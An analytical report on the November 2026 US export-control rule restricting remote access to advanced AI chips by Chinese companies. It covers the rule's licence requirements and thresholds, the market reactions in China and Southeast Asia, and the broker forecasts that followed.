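# Market and supply-chain effects of the November 2026 US rule on remote access to AI chips

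## What the rule requires and why Chinese companies rent chips abroad

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of its most advanced artificial intelligence chips to China. In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive technology, extended those restrictions to chips outside China that Chinese customers use remotely. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (BIS, 2026), or "the November rule", is an interim final rule, which takes effect immediately while the agency still takes comments and may amend it.

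The rule's remote-access licence requirement covers data centres anywhere in the world that supply significant computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. Its five-country licence requirement covers shipments of advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS also tightened checks on foundries such as TSMC and Samsung, which manufacture chips designed by other companies.

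Before the rule, many companies and lenders had already put money into the business it regulates. Chinese AI developers were renting chips, and operators in Southeast Asia had built data centres to serve them. Investors can follow Chinese chip and technology companies through the STAR 50, a Shanghai share index weighted towards them. They also read sell-side research, which is investment analysis from banks and brokers that also earn money from trading and share issues.

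### How the rental business grew up

The first US controls on AI chips date from 7 October 2022, and BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) followed a year later. Since November 2023, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits*, exporters have also needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company that is headquartered in China or whose ultimate parent (the company at the top of its ownership chain) is headquartered there. The requirement applies even when the chips are delivered to an office in another country, so a Beijing company could not avoid the controls by having chips sent to its Singapore subsidiary. BIS repeated this in guidance of 31 May 2026.

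Washington did allow some direct sales. Under a January 2026 rule in the Federal Register, BIS reviews applications to sell China chips roughly in the class of Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming it will refuse them as it did before. A seller may ship to China and Macau no more than half as much of a product as it ships for use in the United States, and the buyer must screen its own users to prevent unauthorised remote access to the chips. *AI: Threading the US/China Needle, Without Jensen* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter essay based largely on a Wall Street Journal investigation, notes that Nvidia's better Blackwell chips never received approval for China.

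Renting had no comparable limits. Remote access means using chips in a distant data centre over a network, usually by paying for computing time, without owning or importing them. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) traces the legal basis for this to an advisory opinion of January 2009, in which BIS concluded that providing computing capacity through a grid or cloud is not subject to the export regulations. BIS reaffirmed that view in 2014. Export law covers the movement of goods, software and technical knowledge. A customer in Hangzhou who sends data to a server in Malaysia and gets results back receives no chip or controlled software, so on this reading there is no export to China.

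Under these two positions, a Chinese company could use an advanced Nvidia chip abroad but could not freely take delivery of one. It therefore needed to rent from a company whose headquarters and ultimate parent were outside China.

Several kinds of company filled that role. Hyperscalers are very large cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, that build their own data centres. Neoclouds are smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips, which they often buy with borrowed money. Developers put up the building and supply power and cooling, while someone else owns the machines. According to Parekh's summary, ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, is the anchor tenant for roughly $2.5 billion of hardware that Aolani Cloud has in Malaysia, and reportedly accounts for most of the business of the data-centre company DayOne. Alibaba plans to use Nvidia-powered servers at a site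 in Senawang with backing from BlackRock, the American asset manager. Malaysia has drawn more than $34 billion of data-centre investment, mostly from US and Chinese companies, and industry leaders credit much of the growth to Chinese customers.

Nvidia knew of this trade and tried to manage it. According to Parekh, the company capped the share of Chinese customers at its cloud partners abroad at somewhere between 30 and 49 percent, and wanted those partners to drop any managers or investors from China. Such limits would help a partner avoid looking like a disguised Chinese company. They did not cap the total computing power a tenant could rent, since a larger data centre could hold a larger Chinese customer at the same percentage. Parekh is openly sympathetic to Nvidia's argument for selling abroad, but the details about tenants come from the Journal's reporting.

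The US could have closed the route earlier. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have set up a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. In May 2025, under President Trump, BIS announced that it would not enforce that rule and would replace it, but the replacement did not appear for eighteen months. Even under the guidance of May 2026, bona fide data centre operators could keep using the chips they already had "until further notice", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* (2026). Anyone who built for Chinese tenants in those months could cite a published government position. Smuggling chips into China, however, was illegal throughout.

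### The remote-access licence requirement

BIS chose to regulate the chips rather than the rental contract, so the Chinese tenant does not apply for a licence. Wiley reads the November rule as materially narrowing the old position on cloud computing without, on its face, entirely overturning it. Anyone who exports the items, re-exports them from one foreign country to another, or transfers them within a foreign country needs a licence if they have "knowledge" that the items will go to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to a company from the restricted group. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that this will happen, so a seller gains little by declining to ask.

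The rule covers the advanced chips in classification 3A090 of the US control list and the computers that contain them, in 4A090, together with related items, software and technology. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that high-bandwidth memory, classified as 3A090.c, falls outside this control. The firm also discusses foreign manufacturers that build US chips into their own servers. A foreign product with only a small share of US content is ordinarily not subject to US export rules, but this exemption does not apply where the parties know of the prohibited use.

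The rule still applies after the chips are delivered. If a Thai operator imports chips to serve local banks and rents them to a Chinese AI laboratory a year later, the change of use counts as a transfer, and the owner or operator of the data centre needs a licence for it. Morrison Foerster says this holds whether or not the person who now has the chips took part in the original sale.

Under the headquarters test, the rule covers a customer if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the US list of countries under an arms embargo. That list includes China, with Hong Kong counted as part of China. A Singapore subsidiary of a Shenzhen company therefore counts as Chinese under this test, while the Shanghai office of a German manufacturer does not. Renting through an intermediary does not avoid the rule, because it covers direct and indirect access "to or for"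 the company concerned. BIS expects data centres, foundries and chip exporters to investigate their customers' ownership and control as part of compliance. This may be laborious for an operator whose tenants are resellers.

The volume test has an exact number. "Significant" means more than 12,000,000 of total processing performance, or TPP, the unit in which US export rules measure AI chips. The formula for a single chip is:

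TPP = 2 × multiply-accumulate operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

Most of an AI chip's work consists of multiply-accumulate operations, each of which multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total. The factor of 2 is there because the multiplication and the addition are counted separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits used to store each number. If a chip can run at several bit lengths, the highest result is used. The formula excludes the extra speed that some chips gain by skipping zeros.

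Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, a cabinet-sized rack holding 72 chips of the Blackwell generation, serves as an example. Nvidia's advertised speeds already count the multiplication and the addition separately, so the factor of 2 drops out. Each chip performs about 15,000 trillion four-bit operations per second:

- one chip: 15,000 × 4 = 60,000 TPP
- one rack: 72 × 60,000 = 4,320,000 TPP
- threshold: 12,000,000 ÷ 4,320,000 = about 2.8 racks

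Two racks rented to a Chinese company stay below the limit, which is equivalent to 200 chips, and three exceed it. With the earlier GB200 version, at about 40,000 TPP per chip, the limit is 300 chips, or a little over four racks. With the H100, the leading Nvidia chip of 2023, it is around 760 chips. These are rough conversions from Nvidia's advertised speeds, but they are accurate enough to show the order of magnitude. A small company that fine-tunes a model on a few dozen chips is well below the limit, while a tenant at the scale of ByteDance's arrangement with Aolani is far above it. Because the limit is a fixed amount of computing power, fewer racks fit under it with each faster generation of chips.

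The limit is also low by BIS's recent standards. The AI Diffusion Rule contained an exception for what it treated as low amounts of computing power, up to 26,900,000 TPP a year for each buyer according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking*. That ceiling is more than twice the new limit. The older one applied to yearly shipments to a buyer and the new one applies to what Chinese customers can reach at a data centre, but the comparison shows how little capacity BIS now treats as significant.

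The rule's limit is clearer than its method for adding up computing power. Access counts across "linked data centers", meaning sites that share resources and balance work over a network as if they were one facility. An operator therefore cannot stay under the limit by placing two racks in each of ten connected buildings. Morrison Foerster advises companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power that serves restricted customers from the rest, and regards the threshold and the method of aggregation as key issues for comment. In its introductory pages, BIS refers to computing power for "companies" in one place and "an entity" in another. The two phrases suggest different answers on whether a data centre must add together many small Chinese customers who collectively exceed the limit, though a cautious operator would do so.

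BIS exempted one use, commercial recommender systems, which choose the products or videos that an online shop or social network shows each user. It reasoned that these systems do not pose the same national security threat. The exemption could be important to ByteDance and Alibaba, whose main businesses rely on such systems. It will also be hard to police because the same rack can switch from ranking videos to training a language model within a day, so an operator that relies on the exemption will need a way to tell which task the rack is running.

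BIS will review all other licence applications case by case. This is a milder standard than a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses an application unless the applicant can persuade it otherwise. But companies will have little basis for predicting how BIS will rule until it has decided some cases.

One lawful route seems to remain. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis from the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, observes that Chinese companies may build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The licence requirement applies only when a chip is exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country, so it does not cover a chip that stays in the United States. Nanos, Patel and Sherman note that it is up to the government to close this route.

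### The five-country licence requirement

The second requirement depends on where the chips are going and who will receive them, regardless of who rents them. Anyone who exports advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or transfers them within those countries, now needs a licence. This applies to a Malaysian university that wants racks for its own researchers as well as to a neocloud with Chinese customers. The Commerce Secretary may add countries to the list in consultation with the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

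The main exclusion is for American buyers. No licence is needed if the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States, provided that the exporter or other party moving the chips, rather than the recipient, reports to BIS. A hyperscaler such as Microsoft can therefore keep adding chips to a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, while a Malaysian or Japanese competitor there has to wait for one.

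The remote-access requirement applies to American operators abroad as it does to everyone else, because the exclusion does not cover it. Leaving recommender systems aside, each combination has the following result for new shipments.

| Who receives the chips, and where | Chinese tenants above the threshold? | Remote-access licence | Five-country licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US cloud company in Malaysia | No | Not needed | Not needed, but the supplier reports |
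| US cloud company in Malaysia | Yes | Needed | Not needed, but the supplier reports |
| Malaysian neocloud in Malaysia | No | Not needed | Needed |
| Malaysian neocloud in Malaysia | Yes | Needed | Needed |
| Japanese cloud company in Japan | Yes | Needed | Not needed |

BIS says it chose these countries because of the risk of diversion, the practice of shipping goods to a permitted destination and then moving them on to a forbidden one. In its summary BIS describes the five as presenting a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and a few pages later it calls the risk "unacceptable". Press accounts often confuse this concern with the separate one about renting. Parekh, for instance, describes the country list as aimed at remote access by Chinese customers. Diversion moves the chip itself to China, while renting leaves it in its data centre, so the remedy for diversion is to examine the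 buyer before the chip is shipped.

Some public evidence supports the worry, at least for Southeast Asia. Records seen by the Journal and summarised by Parekh show a company called Megaspeed arranging to send nearly $12 billion of Nvidia chips to companies in China, but they do not establish what arrived. The Malaysian government has said that it will not let the country be used to evade export controls. BIS warned that it would watch for countries that tolerate evasion. It might take measures against them, including import restrictions, further licence requirements and a lower standing in the US export control system.

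### The dates that matter to markets

Sources differ by a day on when the rule was released. The law firms give Monday 16 November 2026, when BIS filed it for public inspection, which makes the full text of a federal regulation available before formal publication. BIS (2026) dated its press release Sunday 15 November and credited the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing the rule. The difference can matter to a study of share prices, because Asian exchanges open on Monday while it is still Sunday evening in Washington. The Journal's investigation into Nvidia's Malaysian business had also appeared that weekend, and Nvidia was due to report its quarterly results on the Tuesday, so several pieces of news about the same companies arrived within about three days.

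The rule took effect on 19 November, when it was published in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. From that day, new shipments to the five countries needed a licence unless an exclusion applied, and so did new shipments for any data centre above the remote-access threshold.

Morrison Foerster describes a conditional 30-day savings clause that lets qualifying shipments already en route be completed under the old terms. Thirty days from 19 November is Saturday 19 December, but federal deadlines that fall on a weekend usually move to the next working day, which would be Monday 21 December. The 60-day comment period would end on 18 January 2027, a public holiday, and the firm gives the closing date as 19 January. BIS can change any part of the rule, including the threshold, after reading the comments.

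The longest deadline applies to data centres that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies before 19 November. To continue, they must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the effective date, or "face future export restrictions". An operator whose application is still pending at BIS on that date will have missed the deadline, because the clause requires it to have obtained the licence. The penalty is unusual in that, as worded, it puts the operator's future chip deliveries at risk but does not declare the existing rental unlawful once the deadline passes. It may be nearly as effective as a ban for a business that has to keep buying new chips to stay competitive. Morrison Foerster also finds in the rule "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that gave Chinese companies remote access, so an operator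 that ends its Chinese contracts by February may still face questions about previous years.

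## What share prices did before and after the rule

Chinese AI shares had crashed before BIS announced the November rule. The Straits Times' *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), a Reuters analysis of 27 October, reported that the STAR 50 had fallen 40% in less than four months, losing some US$480 billion in market value. The CSI 300, which tracks large mainland-listed companies, had dropped about 20% from its June highs. The Nasdaq was then only 6% below its record.

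At its peak, the STAR 50 traded at nearly 250 times its companies' earnings over the previous year. Even after the crash, the ratio was around 100, compared with 30 for the Nasdaq 100. The selling had no obvious trigger, though traders mentioned high share prices, tax bills and the threat that the United States or other countries would ban Chinese equipment from data centres. That threat was most direct for Zhongji Innolight and Eoptolink, which make optical parts for data centres and earn much of their revenue in the United States. Their shares were down roughly 60% from their summer highs.

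Chinese chip designers, which might expect to gain from US export controls, had fallen too. MetaX and Moore Threads had lost half their value since July. Cambricon fell a further 8% during trading on 3 November, which took its market value below 500 billion yuan, according to the Chinese financial site 中金在线's bulletin *快讯：科创50盘中跌近3% 寒武纪跌超8% 市值击穿5000亿大关* (2026). Any gains these companies made later in the month started from these lower prices.

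### The days before the announcement

Nvidia's chief executive and co-founder, Jensen Huang, resigned on Thursday 12 November, after reports of an affair with a woman linked to Megaspeed, the company whose chip shipments the Journal had traced. Huang had prominently opposed tough limits on chip sales to China, so investors took his departure as a sign that US policy would harden. Nvidia closed 4.34% lower that day, while its competitors Broadcom and AMD rose more than 5%. These figures come from headlines in China's National Business Daily, which *恒生科技指数跌超3%，AI大模型“双雄”下挫* (陈, 2026) also used in its report on Hong Kong's close the next day.

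Among the well-known stocks, the two Chinese model developers listed in Hong Kong, Zhipu (also called Z.AI) and MiniMax, fell the most. The table compares that Friday's closing prices with those of Tuesday 17 November, the first trading session after BIS filed the rule.

| Hong Kong close | Friday 13 November | Tuesday 17 November |
|---|---|---|
| Hang Seng index | −1.55% | −1.03% |
| Hang Seng Tech index | −3.02% | −1.14% |
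| Zhipu | about −10% | more than −5% |
| MiniMax | more than −8% | more than −7% |
| Alibaba | more than −3% | more than −5% |
| Baidu | more than −3% | more than −5% |
| Tencent | about −3% | more than −3% |

The Hang Seng Tech index lost 6.5% over the week to 13 November, 曾 (2026) reported in the same newspaper, in *港股持续低迷 恒科跌超3% 智谱又创新低了！*. Lenovo, which makes servers as well as personal computers, fell more than 6% on the Friday. Innolight lost more than 9%, and two makers of printed circuit boards, Victory Giant and Kinwong, each lost more than 13%. 曾 attributed the falls in optical and circuit-board shares to the slump in AI shares overseas.

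Shares in Chinese chip designers rose instead. By Friday's lunch break in Shanghai, Cambricon was heading for a weekly gain of about 22%, its best in six months, and Hygon, which also designs processors, for a gain of 7%, according to Reuters, as summarised by China Money Network. Much of Cambricon's rise came on Thursday morning, and at 10:06 it was up more than 11% on the day, according to *科创50指数涨幅扩大至4%* (2026), a bulletin from the Chinese business news service 第一财经. It was still Wednesday evening in New York, which makes it hard to say how much of the rally Huang's departure can explain. Not every Chinese chip company benefited at first. Hua Hong, a foundry, was down 6.69% in Hong Kong on Friday afternoon, according to 钛媒体's *AI大模型等港股热门概念股跌幅扩大，智谱跌超11%*.

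The same Reuters report said investors feared that Washington would restrict the remote use of chips as well as exports. Friday's prices may therefore have reflected some of the rule's effect before investors had read the text.

### The first session after the announcement

Reuters reported that data-centre shares across Southeast Asia fell on Tuesday 17 November (Latiff and Kok, 2026, *US AI chip curbs threaten Southeast Asia data centre boom, shares tumble*). BIS's press release is dated Sunday, but the timing of the fall better fits a release during Monday's working day in Washington, after Asian exchanges had closed.

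In Hong Kong the split between chip makers and chip users was much clearer than it had been on Friday. Biren, which designs AI chips, closed more than 8% higher, according to *恒生科技指数跌超1%，AI大模型“双雄”下挫，芯片股走强* (陈, 2026). Hua Hong rose nearly 8%, more than reversing its fall on Friday afternoon, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, gained over 6%. Shares in companies that need computing power fell, as the table shows. One would expect this pattern from the rule, because if Alibaba or MiniMax can no longer rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, they have less capacity for their own models and more reason to buy from a Chinese designer, whose chips a Chinese foundry may well make.

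On the mainland, the STAR 50 fell more than 1% in early trading but was up more than 3% by midday, according to 每日经济新闻's *午评：科创50指数半日涨超3% 芯片产业链集体反弹* (2026). It closed at 1,221.19, up only 0.62%, according to 金融界's *A股收评：沪指跌0.5%，创业板跌超1%* (2026). More than 4,100 mainland shares fell that day, and ChiNext, Shenzhen's index of growth companies, lost 1.2%.

The STAR 50 rose by more than 2% on Wednesday 18 November. Two companies that rent out computing power, QingCloud and Hongjing Technology, rose by the 20% daily limit, as 中金在线's *收评：科创50指数涨超2% 沪深两市成交额仅1.37万亿* (2026) reported. Investors may have expected Chinese customers to rent at home instead of abroad. But turnover in Shanghai and Shenzhen was the lowest of the year, at 1.37 trillion yuan, and when trading is thin, fairly small orders can move share prices a lot.

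Zhipu's shares fell 22% and MiniMax's 34% in the two weeks to Friday 20 November, according to Reuters figures repeated in The News International's *US rules target Chinese AI firms with risk of 30% downturn* (2026). The 30% in that headline is a forecast. Each company lost roughly 14% on 13 and 17 November combined, the two days with the clearest news. This was most of Zhipu's two-week fall but less than half of MiniMax's.

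### Southeast Asian data-centre shares

Malaysian companies fell further on 17 November than most of the Chinese ones. During trading, YTL Power, which works with Nvidia on AI infrastructure, was down nearly 10% and its parent YTL Corp was down 8%, according to Latiff and Kok. The builders Sunway Construction and Gamuda and the electricity company Tenaga Nasional also fell. In Singapore, Frencken, a supplier to the chip-equipment maker ASML, lost 3.91% and the chip-testing company AEM 2.9%.

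Two smaller companies had the steepest recorded losses. MN Holdings fell as much as 19.35%, to 2.71 ringgit, and Critical Holdings as much as 19.51%, to 1.65 ringgit. EconoTimes' *Malaysian Data Center Stocks Fall After U.S. AI Chip Rule* (2026), citing The Edge Malaysia, noted that these were the day's lows, not closing prices. Five data-centre shares fell sharply enough to trigger a suspension of intraday short selling, which is selling borrowed shares and buying them back the same day. The Star's *Data centre-related stocks under pressure with five counters triggering IDSS suspension* (2026) called the sell-off a knee-jerk reaction to the licensing news.

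The selling spread to suppliers in countries outside the five-country licence requirement. Delta Electronics, Asia Vital Components and Auras in Taiwan, and Mitsui Kinzoku and Furukawa Electric in Japan, all lost more than 5% during the session. If Malaysian operators cannot get chips, they also buy less power, cooling and wiring equipment.

All these regional figures are intraday prices. The Malaysian company's 19% fall was measured at the day's low, and its shares may have closed well above that. The fall is therefore not directly comparable with MiniMax's 7% loss, which was measured at the close.

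### Two rebounds with the rule unchanged

Nvidia's board reinstated Huang on Monday 23 November. Before the close, Hong (2026) reported in *Wall Street just put a $1 trillion price on Jensen Huang* that Nvidia's shares had risen more than 31% that day, lifting the company's value from roughly $3 trillion to about $4 trillion. By noon the Nasdaq 100 was up 6.8% and the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies, was up nearly 5%.

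A 31% rise makes up for a fall of about 24%. Hong says the rise reversed much, but not all, of what Nvidia had lost since Huang left, so the total loss must have been larger than that. Only 4.34 points of the loss came on the first day. The rest built up over the next six sessions, during which BIS announced the rule, Nvidia reported its results and halted some shipments, and the chairman told investors that the board did not intend to bring Huang back.

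BIS had not changed the rule by 23 November, yet Nvidia's shares recovered most of their loss. This suggests that the leadership crisis was the larger cause of the fall. The evidence is not conclusive, because President Trump had pressed for Huang's return and some investors thought it might resolve regulatory problems, according to AsiaOne's *Jensen Huang's stunning Nvidia return sparks relief for battered AI trade* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. They may therefore also have expected a gentler policy towards Nvidia.

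Chinese shares had their own rebound on Friday 27 November. The State Council, China's cabinet, called that day for a greater role for the "national team", a loose group of state-backed investors that buy shares when markets are in trouble. Its main member is Central Huijin, an arm of China's sovereign wealth fund. According to Yicai Global's *China to Give Greater Role to State-Backed Funds to Steady Capital Market* (2026), mainland and Hong Kong shares jumped in the afternoon, after the cabinet published its statement.

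The STAR 50 closed up 15.07%, its third-largest daily gain ever, and Cambricon and Hygon each rose more than 18%, as 中金在线's *科创50，今日涨幅居历史第三* (2026) reported. Fifty-nine shares on Shanghai's technology board hit their 20% daily limit. The Hang Seng Tech index gained 6%, according to 中财网's *国家队强势护盘 A股大涨4%创两年最大涨幅* (2026). Cambricon moved more that day, on a cabinet statement, than on any day around the US announcement for which a figure is available.

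After the rally, the broader indices were slightly above their 17 November levels, by 0.6% in Shanghai and 1.6% in Shenzhen. Xinhua's *China's major stock indexes surge, chip shares rally* (2026) gives closes of 3,606.49 for the Shanghai Composite, up 3.73%, and 10,814.02 for the Shenzhen Component, up 7.24%. Those gains imply that Shanghai had fallen about 3% and Shenzhen about 5% between 17 and 26 November.

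Investors were buying on the expectation of state buying, but the evidence does not establish that state purchases caused the jump. Reuters' *What is China’s ‘national team’ and can it stop the stock market* (2026) notes that there are no public details of how the national team trades, and that the cabinet gave none about what would change. Investors also had other support, since the authorities had recently cut the deposit required to buy shares with borrowed money, according to Liu (2026), in *China’s State Council meeting calls for greater role by ‘national team’*. One afternoon's trading cannot show whether the buyers stayed into December.

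Reuters reported that the CSI 300 had fallen about 20% since late June, the same rough figure as a month earlier. By this broad measure, most of the fall in Chinese shares came before Huang's resignation or the rule.

### What an event study can separate

Economists use a method called an event study to judge how much of a share's movement belongs to a particular piece of news. It starts from the share's usual relation to the market. A researcher compares the share's daily returns with those of an index, typically over several months before the event, and estimates how far the share tends to move when the index moves by 1%. This number is called beta. In its simplest form, which ignores any steady drift in the share's price, the calculation is:

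- expected return = beta × index return
- unexplained return = actual return − expected return

Suppose the index falls 2%, and a share that normally moves 1.5 times as much falls 8%. The market accounts for 1.5 × 2 = 3 points of the fall, and the other 5 are unexplained. If the share's unexplained movement on an ordinary day is around 4 points, a fall of 5 could easily be chance.

The same calculation gives a rough estimate for Hong Kong, assuming a beta of 1.5 for illustration. On 17 November, the day after the rule, the Hang Seng Tech index fell 1.14%, so the expected loss for Zhipu and MiniMax was about 1.7% each. Zhipu fell about 3 points more than that, and MiniMax about 5 points more. On 13 November, the day after Huang's resignation and before BIS had announced anything, the expected loss was about 4.5%. Zhipu fell over 5 points more than expected, and MiniMax over 3 points more.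 Zhipu therefore did worse relative to the market on the day after the resignation than on the day after the rule.

Neither result is far outside Zhipu's usual price swings in 2026. National Business Daily headlines record falls of more than 10% at some point in the day on 19 May, 9 June, 23 June, 26 June, 2 July and 8 September. In a share this volatile, a further loss of 3 points is weak evidence of any effect.

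The estimate of beta would also be poor. A researcher would normally estimate it from the months before November, but those were the months of the crash, when shares were unlikely to move with indices in their usual way. Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu carry a lot of weight in the Hang Seng Tech index, so if the rule pushed them down, it pushed the index down as well, and the calculation would count part of the rule's effect as general market movement. Mainland exchanges also limit daily price moves, which can spread the reaction to a single piece of news over several days.

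### Why the rule's effect stays mixed with others

Better data would solve some of these problems, but not the overlap of events. An event study subtracts the whole market's movement from the change in a company's share price. It cannot divide what remains among the many pieces of news that reached the same companies at the same time in November.

Huang's departure and the halted shipments are the hardest events to separate from the rule, because all three gave investors reason to expect that Chinese companies would get fewer Nvidia chips. Each would be expected to hurt MiniMax and help Cambricon. The divergence between chip users and chip makers on 17 November counts against a general loss of faith in AI, which should have pulled both groups down, but it doesn't show whether the rule or Nvidia's other troubles moved the prices. The events also may not be independent. *Chinese tech firms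 fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*, an Associated Press report (Chan, 2026), describes the rule as coming in the wake of the resignation.

Other news affected particular companies. The possible US ban on new Chinese optical transceivers, which convert electrical signals into light, is enough to explain losses at Innolight and Eoptolink, and investors had known of it since October. Alibaba faced a shareholder lawsuit. On 19 November it published quarterly results and warned about the rule, so its next price movement reflected investors' reactions to both. Another US proposal would make American companies disclose their use of Chinese AI models, so Zhipu and MiniMax could lose customers however many chips they have.

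These moves came during a wider fall in AI shares. National Business Daily reported in a headline dated 16 November that the Philadelphia Semiconductor index, which tracks US-listed chip companies, was down more than 5%. The S&P 500 had entered a correction, usually defined as a fall of at least 10% from a recent peak, before Huang's return. According to AsiaOne, investors doubted that spending on data centres would earn enough, and expected the Democrats' midterm victory to bring more political resistance to building them. Markets also faced an oil shock on 12 November, amid reports of an attack on Iran and of tankers on fire in the Strait of Hormuz.

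The falls in Malaysian shares are probably the best share-price evidence that the rule itself had an effect. The rule names Malaysia, the shares fell in the first session after its release, and a builder in Kuala Lumpur has little to do with Alibaba's lawsuit or Chinese optical parts. But the Megaspeed affair had already led investors to expect closer scrutiny of the region's data centres. Comparing companies within Malaysia would be a better test. If the rule caused the falls, shares in contractors that build for American cloud companies, whose chips need no five-country licence, should have fallen less than shares in contractors whose customers depend on Chinese tenants.

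## What brokers forecast for Chinese AI shares

The most precise-looking forecast about the November rule is a "30% downturn" for Chinese AI companies, which appeared in a headline in The News International, a Pakistani newspaper, on 20 November. The figure does not appear again in the article, either from an analyst or in the passages credited to Reuters, so its origin is unknown. The newspaper also does not specify whether share prices, earnings or cloud growth would fall, over what period, or under what conditions.

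The only analyst in the article is Neil Shah, vice president of research at Counterpoint Research, which studies technology markets. His forecast was about technology, not shares, and included no percentages. He thought closing the gap with the best US models "before 2028, or even by 2030, looks difficult". He expected the restrictions to harm the training of frontier models more than inference, which is the running of existing models, and to hurt start-ups such as Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and DeepSeek more than Alibaba and Tencent.

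There are two plausible explanations for the headline, though no source confirms either. The line beneath it is about cloud growth. A day before the headline, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, suggested that the company's cloud growth could slow to between 30% and 45% before recovering to 50% or more by 2028, according to *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026). If the number came from there, the newspaper mistook slower growth for a fall. The number may instead have come from MiniMax's 34% loss over two weeks, which the article also mentions, but that loss had already happened. Either way, the headline is not evidence that a broker expected Chinese AI shares to fall by 30%.

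### Warnings from before the rule

Two better-documented warnings appeared on Friday 13 November, three days before BIS filed the rule. China Money Network, relaying Reuters, reported that the research firm Gavekal Dragonomics saw stricter US controls on advanced chips and on chipmaking equipment as a major risk to China's AI industry. Gavekal thought these controls could come as early as the end of the year.

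Gavekal was right about the timing and about chips. The other half of its warning concerned tighter limits on chipmaking equipment, which had not been imposed by early December, as the rule's two licence requirements target only AI chips. Limits on chips may help Chinese designers such as Cambricon, but tighter limits on equipment would make it harder for the foundries that manufacture their chips to expand, which would hurt the shares that investors bought after the rule.

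Chelsey Tam, a senior equity analyst at the investment research company Morningstar, told Reuters that Chinese companies with large language model businesses could suffer if the US government further limited their access to American chips. The government did so within days. Tam's remark, as reported, includes no estimate of the damage to profits or share prices, so investors can't use it to judge whether the shares were already cheap enough.

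Both warnings appeared the day after Jensen Huang resigned from Nvidia. Reuters reported his departure as part of the reasoning, along with the mood in Congress, where House Speaker Mike Johnson had said on the Thursday that a consensus was forming on restricting chip exports to China. Huang returned eleven days later, but *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) still described China's chip shortage as "far from over" and said the industry could no longer rely on him to secure Nvidia's advanced chips. His return weakened one reason for the 13 November forecasts, but by then the rule itself was a stronger reason for them.

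### The Jefferies argument about cheap Chinese models

In June and July 2026, Christopher Wood, global head of equity strategy at the investment bank Jefferies, had instead warned that competition from Chinese AI could hurt American shares. He made the argument in *GREED & fear*, his weekly letter to investors.

*Jefferies warns AI malinvestment, not chip supply, will end current tech cycle*, a 27 June report by the Indian news agency ANI, gives the first version of Wood's warning. He saw the danger to the boom in technology shares as a sudden loss of investor confidence, rather than a glut of chips. Investors might conclude that the hyperscalers, OpenAI and Anthropic could not earn a return on their spending, and funding might then dry up quickly. Circular deals would make matters worse. Nvidia, for instance, was financing OpenAI to buy Nvidia's own chips, so a loss of confidence in one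 company would reduce the other's sales.

The Chinese company Zhipu had launched GLM-5.2 on 13 June. Wood, who said he was no expert, passed on the view of "more informed sources" that the model was almost Anthropic's equal in the corporate market at a quarter of the cost per token. Developers measure and charge for a model's work in tokens, which are small pieces of text. If a customer can get similar work for a quarter of the price, an American company has to cut its own price or lose the customer, and either way it earns less from the data centres it has built.

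Wood supported this with figures from OpenRouter, a service through which developers use models from many companies. The leading Chinese models processed 4.37 trillion tokens a week in late April and 21.37 trillion in the week ended 21 June, when the leading US models processed 5.76 trillion. IANS's *US AI boom faces threat from cheaper Chinese models* (2026) cites Wood's July letter, which put the Chinese models at 36.39 trillion tokens and the US models at 7.39 trillion in the week ended 19 July.

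The lead of nearly five to one is only on OpenRouter, whose figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic and people who use their apps. Lower prices also make the lead smaller in revenue than in tokens. If every Chinese token cost a quarter as much as an American one, five times the tokens would bring in only about 25% more revenue. The figures suggest that developers were willing to switch to cheaper models, but they are weaker evidence that Chinese companies were earning the money American ones had hoped for.

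In July Wood went further and warned that cheap Chinese models could destroy a great deal of capital in the US stock market. He called China a "technological peer" in AI and thought markets had not fully priced in its progress. He also noted that American companies were funding more of the boom with debt and less with their own cash. He wrote that the key issue was when investors would start to worry about returns.

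Wood wrote these letters four months before the rule, so they do not forecast its effects. The rule does weaken one of his assumptions, that Chinese developers will keep matching American models at a lower price, because a developer that cannot rent Nvidia chips abroad will probably train its next model more slowly. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the possible lag behind competitors at up to nine months. A CNBC report cited by Tao (2026), in *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives*, raised the possibility of a wider gap between the best Chinese and US models through 2027.

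Both accounts cite limited access to chips and American efforts to stop distillation, in which a developer trains its model on a stronger model's answers. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* also describes pressure on Chinese developers from both the US government and their American rivals. If the gap widens, investors will struggle to tell how much of it the rule caused.

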